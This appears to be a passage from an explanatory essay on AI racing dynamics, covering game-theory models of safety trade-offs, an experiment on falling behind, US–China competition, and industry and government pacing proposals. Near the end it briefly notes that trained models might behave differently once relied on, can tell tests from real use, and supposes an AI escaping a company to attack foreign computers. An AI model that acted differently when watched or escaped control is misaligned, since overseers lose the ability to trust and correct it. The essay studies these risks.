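To bring this below 5%, the leader would have to stop each warhead with a probability of about 99.97%. This assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others', but a way to track every submarine could defeat many warheads at once, and one unnoticed flaw in the defences could let them all through. The leader also couldn't test the whole system before relying on it. Very advanced AI might solve these problems, but a somewhat less advanced rival could use its own AI to hide its weapons or build more of them.

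Rivals might also act before the leader is ready. Davidson deliberately leaves this out, but it could change his result. Suppose each country's military effort in his example is proportional to its output. The contest formula then gives the smaller country a 33% chance of winning a war at the start, 25% in year 25, 14% in year 40 and 2% in year 49. If it expects the larger country to dominate it eventually, it has a reason to fight early.

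The leader could promise to leave its rivals alone, but they would have to believe it would keep the promise once it was 51 times as large. Davidson suggests that AI might help countries make commitments they can't break. So far this is only an idea, and rivals would need to trust whatever system enforced the commitments.

Sabotage would take fewer resources than war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on its data centres, which are large and hard to hide. Even limited damage would matter if growth were superexponential. If sabotage destroyed a tenth of the larger country's economy at the start, that economy would be about 8 times the size of the smaller one in year 49, instead of 51 times. But it would still reach 51 times the size of the smaller one in less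 than six more years, so the saboteurs would have to keep attacking, and each attack could start a war.

Nuclear weapons would also protect a follower better against invasion than against being outgrown. A government can credibly threaten to use them if foreign troops are marching on its capital, but a threat to start a nuclear war over factories in another country or solar panels in space would be much harder to believe.

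## How racing affects safety, and when rivals slow down

A government that expects a rival's lead to become permanent may accept dangers that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose that it values winning an AI race at 100 and a disaster that ruins everybody at 0. If it goes slowly, its rival wins safely. If it races, each side has an even chance of winning, but the winner causes a disaster with probability $d$. Let $v$ be the value it places on a world in which the rival has won. It should race if

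$$(1-d)\,\frac{100+v}{2}>v$$

A government that would find the rival's victory tolerable, with $v$ at 80, should race only if the risk of disaster is below 11%. If $v$ is 20, it should accept a risk of up to 67%, and if $v$ is 0, any risk short of certainty. A government that believes the prize is decisive will accept the same risk whether or not it is right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

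### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth $1-e$. Enmity, $e$, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival wins safely, and at 1 it thinks that is as bad as a disaster.

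Suppose that there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. The follower can win by choosing a safety level just over $\Delta$ below the leader's. That is worth doing if $s-\Delta$ is more than $(1-e)s$, so the leader can be only as safe as

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or 1, if that is lower. A bigger lead allows more safety, and more enmity allows less. If $e$ is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70%.

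Now suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that each capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. With $n$ teams, each chooses

$$s=\frac{\mu}{ne}$$

again up to a maximum of 1, so extra teams make the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability chooses $c/(1+e(n-1))$. The table uses these formulas to calculate the average risk of disaster with two teams.

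| Range of capabilities, $\mu$ | Enmity, $e$ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capabilities vary a lot, a team that doesn't know how capable the teams are has little reason to cut safety, because the cut probably won't change who wins. If the teams can see that they are close, the one behind can overtake with a small cut, and the leader has to cut safety too to stay ahead.

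Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that more information increases the danger. Teams that know neither capability are the safest in every row, but in the last row, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't adjust it later in response to what they know about a rival.

### An experiment on falling behind

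For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play companies in a two-player race. Many dropped out or never found a partner, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, for example, a player who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds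 had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made almost no difference to how often people chose Unsafe, with an effect size (Cohen's $d$) of 0.03, where 0.2 usually counts as small. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% version later, and players chose Unsafe somewhat more often in it than in the other two, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the regressions agree on this one.)

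The other results come from analyses that the researchers decided on after seeing the data. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant ($p=0.048$) and lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again when ahead.

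So the experiment gives stronger evidence that people copy an opponent's risk-taking than it does for the claim in its title. Even so, it doesn't clearly show that the opponent's risk-taking caused the player's, because the opponent may have been reacting to the player's earlier choices. In the game, a player's recklessness could ruin only that player, whereas an AI disaster could also harm rivals and everyone else.

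### Two firms and a shared risk of disaster

A shared risk gives rivals a common interest in slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises by $g$ units a year, where $g$ is between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

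A firm with capability $A_i$ and a rival with capability $A_j$ earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$$

Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so both firms earn more when both advance. In the simplest version, the yearly risk above the threshold is a constant, $\lambda$. If $r$ is the rate at which firms discount the future, the two joint strategies are worth

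$$\text{Pacing: } \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad \text{Racing: } \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}$$

to each firm, in years of current profit. "Pacing" here means that both firms start at the threshold and advance exactly as fast as it does. They prefer pacing to racing if

$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

For example, if $g$ is 0.5 and $\alpha-\beta$ is 0.04, profits grow by 4% a year when both race and 2% a year when both pace. Racing adds 2 percentage points of growth, so it isn't worthwhile if the yearly risk of disaster is 2% or more.

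This preference doesn't guarantee that they will pace. If the firms are level and only one slows down, the other still crosses the threshold. The firm that slowed faces the same risk and also falls behind, so a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. A firm that is ahead can remove the risk for a while by slowing down, but it loses its lead, and the danger returns when the rival catches up and keeps racing. Slowing down alone is worthwhile for a leader only if the risk is above $(1-g)\alpha$.

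The table adds some more illustrative numbers, with $\alpha$ at 0.10, $\beta$ at 0.06 and $r$ at 0.05.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 33 | Racing |
| 3% | 25 | 33 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 14 | 33 | Pacing |

In the middle row, pacing is worth a third more to both firms, but they may still race because each expects the other to. Pacing can last if both firms would race forever once either stopped, because each knows it would then lose the benefits of pacing.

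Waiting too long to agree can also make pacing impossible. If the firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up. During the pause, their profits don't grow and the danger remains. At a yearly risk of 3%, a pause is worth it only if it lasts less than about 6.4 years. With $g$ at 0.5, each year of racing adds a year to the pause, so firms that had raced for seven years would prefer to keep racing.

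These percentages are much too low for AI companies today. The model applies only if profits grow more slowly than the discount rate, but revenue at the leading companies has recently multiplied several times a year. If $\alpha-\beta$ were 0.4, the firms would accept a yearly risk of up to 20% before they preferred to pace. On the other hand, the model's firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

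Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. With the numbers above and a risk of 3%, racing in secret would benefit a firm only if the delay were almost 12 years. At a risk of 2.1%, where the firms only slightly prefer pacing, a delay of 13 months would be enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models.

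Information about a rival therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model but often does harm in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's. It helps in the first because firms can respond to what they see, which discourages cheating. Without an agreement to slow down, publishing capabilities might just show a follower how little safety it would have to give up to win.

### Why companies race

Gan uses a model of three American AI companies to separate the motives for racing. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when AI is better than human scientists in every field. Companies that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates.

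A company in the model has three reasons to hurry. It would rather have its money sooner, it counts only a third of the catastrophe risk that its own research creates, and arriving before its rivals gives it a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Because of these, it accepts another month of delay only if that month removes a lot of danger. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. The month has to cut this by at least

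$$0.25\%+0.50\%+7.5\%\approx8.3\%$$

The three terms represent impatience, the risk that the companies don't count, and the prize. A rule that bound all three companies equally would remove the last two terms, because the companies would weigh the whole risk and one of them would win the prize anyway.

| | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three motives | 18 months | 75% |
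| Each company counts all the risk from its own research | About 37 months | 33% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all companies | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on the order in which one removes the motives for racing. Removing the prize first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible reduction. Removing it last accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%, or 44% in a milder version where full-speed racing carries a 25% risk.

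These shares partly reflect how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then chose how strongly the prize depends on speed so that it would account for whatever the other motives couldn't explain. The calculation therefore gives stronger evidence that impatience and uncounted risk are too weak to explain very fast racing than it does for any exact share due to the prize.

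If only one company slows down, the risk falls much less than under a common rule. When one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Even the best common rule that delays the end of the period by no more than a year leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe.

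### Arguments for and against racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead of China, because he feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He also thought that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use some of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

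Rendall and colleagues reply that the leader might not choose to use its lead this way. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants to dominate AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China either to accept American terms or to lose a confrontation with losses that the United States could bear.

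Racing also uses up time that could go to safety work. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in six years without a race but in four years with one, and that racing gives the United States a one-year lead. Even if the country uses the whole lead for safety, it has only five years to prepare instead of six.

The best counterargument is that China might race anyway. If China would reach dangerous AI in four years whatever the United States did, American restraint would not create the extra two years and would only change who got there first. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what China would do.

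Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public behaviour. They cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that American companies and officials created almost all of the narrative that China is racing, and they note that many people who promote this narrative work in the technology industry. They add that neither country has adopted the secrecy or controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that the American government has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

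That is reasonable evidence that the Chinese government doesn't have a crash programme. It is less reassuring about what would happen if the United States paused, because Chinese companies have often been only months behind and could reach the same capabilities for commercial reasons.

The strongest argument against racing is that people could lose control of the AI, whoever builds it. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, but many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A system might therefore act differently once people depend on it, and current models can often distinguish tests from real use. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race leaves less time to solve this problem and gives even careful developers a reason to skip precautions.

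Supporters of racing can reply that nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which found it hard to be confident either that the danger is large or that it doesn't exist. Supporters can also say that if the danger is real, it matters even more that the most careful developer wins. This reply is strong if one developer is clearly more careful and has a comfortable lead, but weak in a close race, where the careful developer has to keep up with the careless one.

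China may not be racing now, but it might start if it believes that the United States is. A race could encourage both countries to automate military decisions, which would leave less time to think in a crisis. It could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues accept that it's hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that seem harmless, but they think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other was having an intelligence explosion.

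They recommend working together on safety research even if broader agreements fail. This is a smaller concession than a pause, since neither government has to give up its lead. It would also make whoever finishes first more likely to know how to keep the system under control.

### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not yet exist.

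In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom" and that progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

At the end of that month, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

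In Gan's model, if every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop would be larger if companies that feel safer didn't also race faster.

In November, OpenAI proposed limits on capability itself. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each step up. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure this, as Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). The measure is perplexity, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes as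 a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. For a text of $N$ pieces,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If that probability is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that companies agree not to go below until they have the right safeguards.

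Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models much better at hacking or research.

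Amodei had by then made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Fudenberg and Koh recommend something close to this evaluator access to make pacing last.

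### Whether limits would protect the leaders

The companies asking for limits are also the ones in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and this objection would not apply to limits set by a government. But other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could protect the profits of established companies.

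The form of a limit affects how much it protects the leader. Suppose the leader's capability is 120 and a rival's is 100. If nobody may improve by more than 10% a year, the leader can stay 1.2 times as capable indefinitely. If nobody may go above 130, the leader soon has to stop and the rival can catch up. A ceiling like OpenAI's, which rises for companies that can show good safeguards, could still favour the leaders if only the largest companies can afford the safeguards.

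An agreement among competitors may also be illegal. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings to set safety standards could raise antitrust concerns. Gan's model supports treating a limit on the pace of research differently from an agreement on prices, but doesn't show that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

### American–Chinese talks

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

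Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even a written promise of this kind would not slow AI development, since a country could keep humans involved in military decisions and still race to build better models.

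An incident channel is modest but useful. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the two governments could use the channel to establish that it was an accident. In the models above, rivals race partly because of what they expect from each other, so regular contact could also help the governments agree on a slower pace later. So far they have announced no limits on capabilities, computing power or speed.

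### What is binding and what outsiders can check

The accord, the companies' proposals and the announced American–Chinese understandings don't legally oblige anyone to slow down. The laws that bind developers mostly concern disclosure and safety. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed it or either of its two main alternatives.

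Outsiders can check some promises more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework or hired an auditor. An evaluator with access to a company's unreleased models can test how capable they are. METR did this at Anthropic, although readers had to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Perplexity is easy to calculate if a company hands over the right model and hasn't trained it on the test text. It is much harder to show that the company has no better model elsewhere.

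The problem is worse between countries. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that governments might not accept the monitoring a limit would need. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could probably find most of the computing power, but they would also have to know what it was being used for. As software improves, a developer needs fewer chips to reach the same capability, so a hardware limit would have to become stricter over time.
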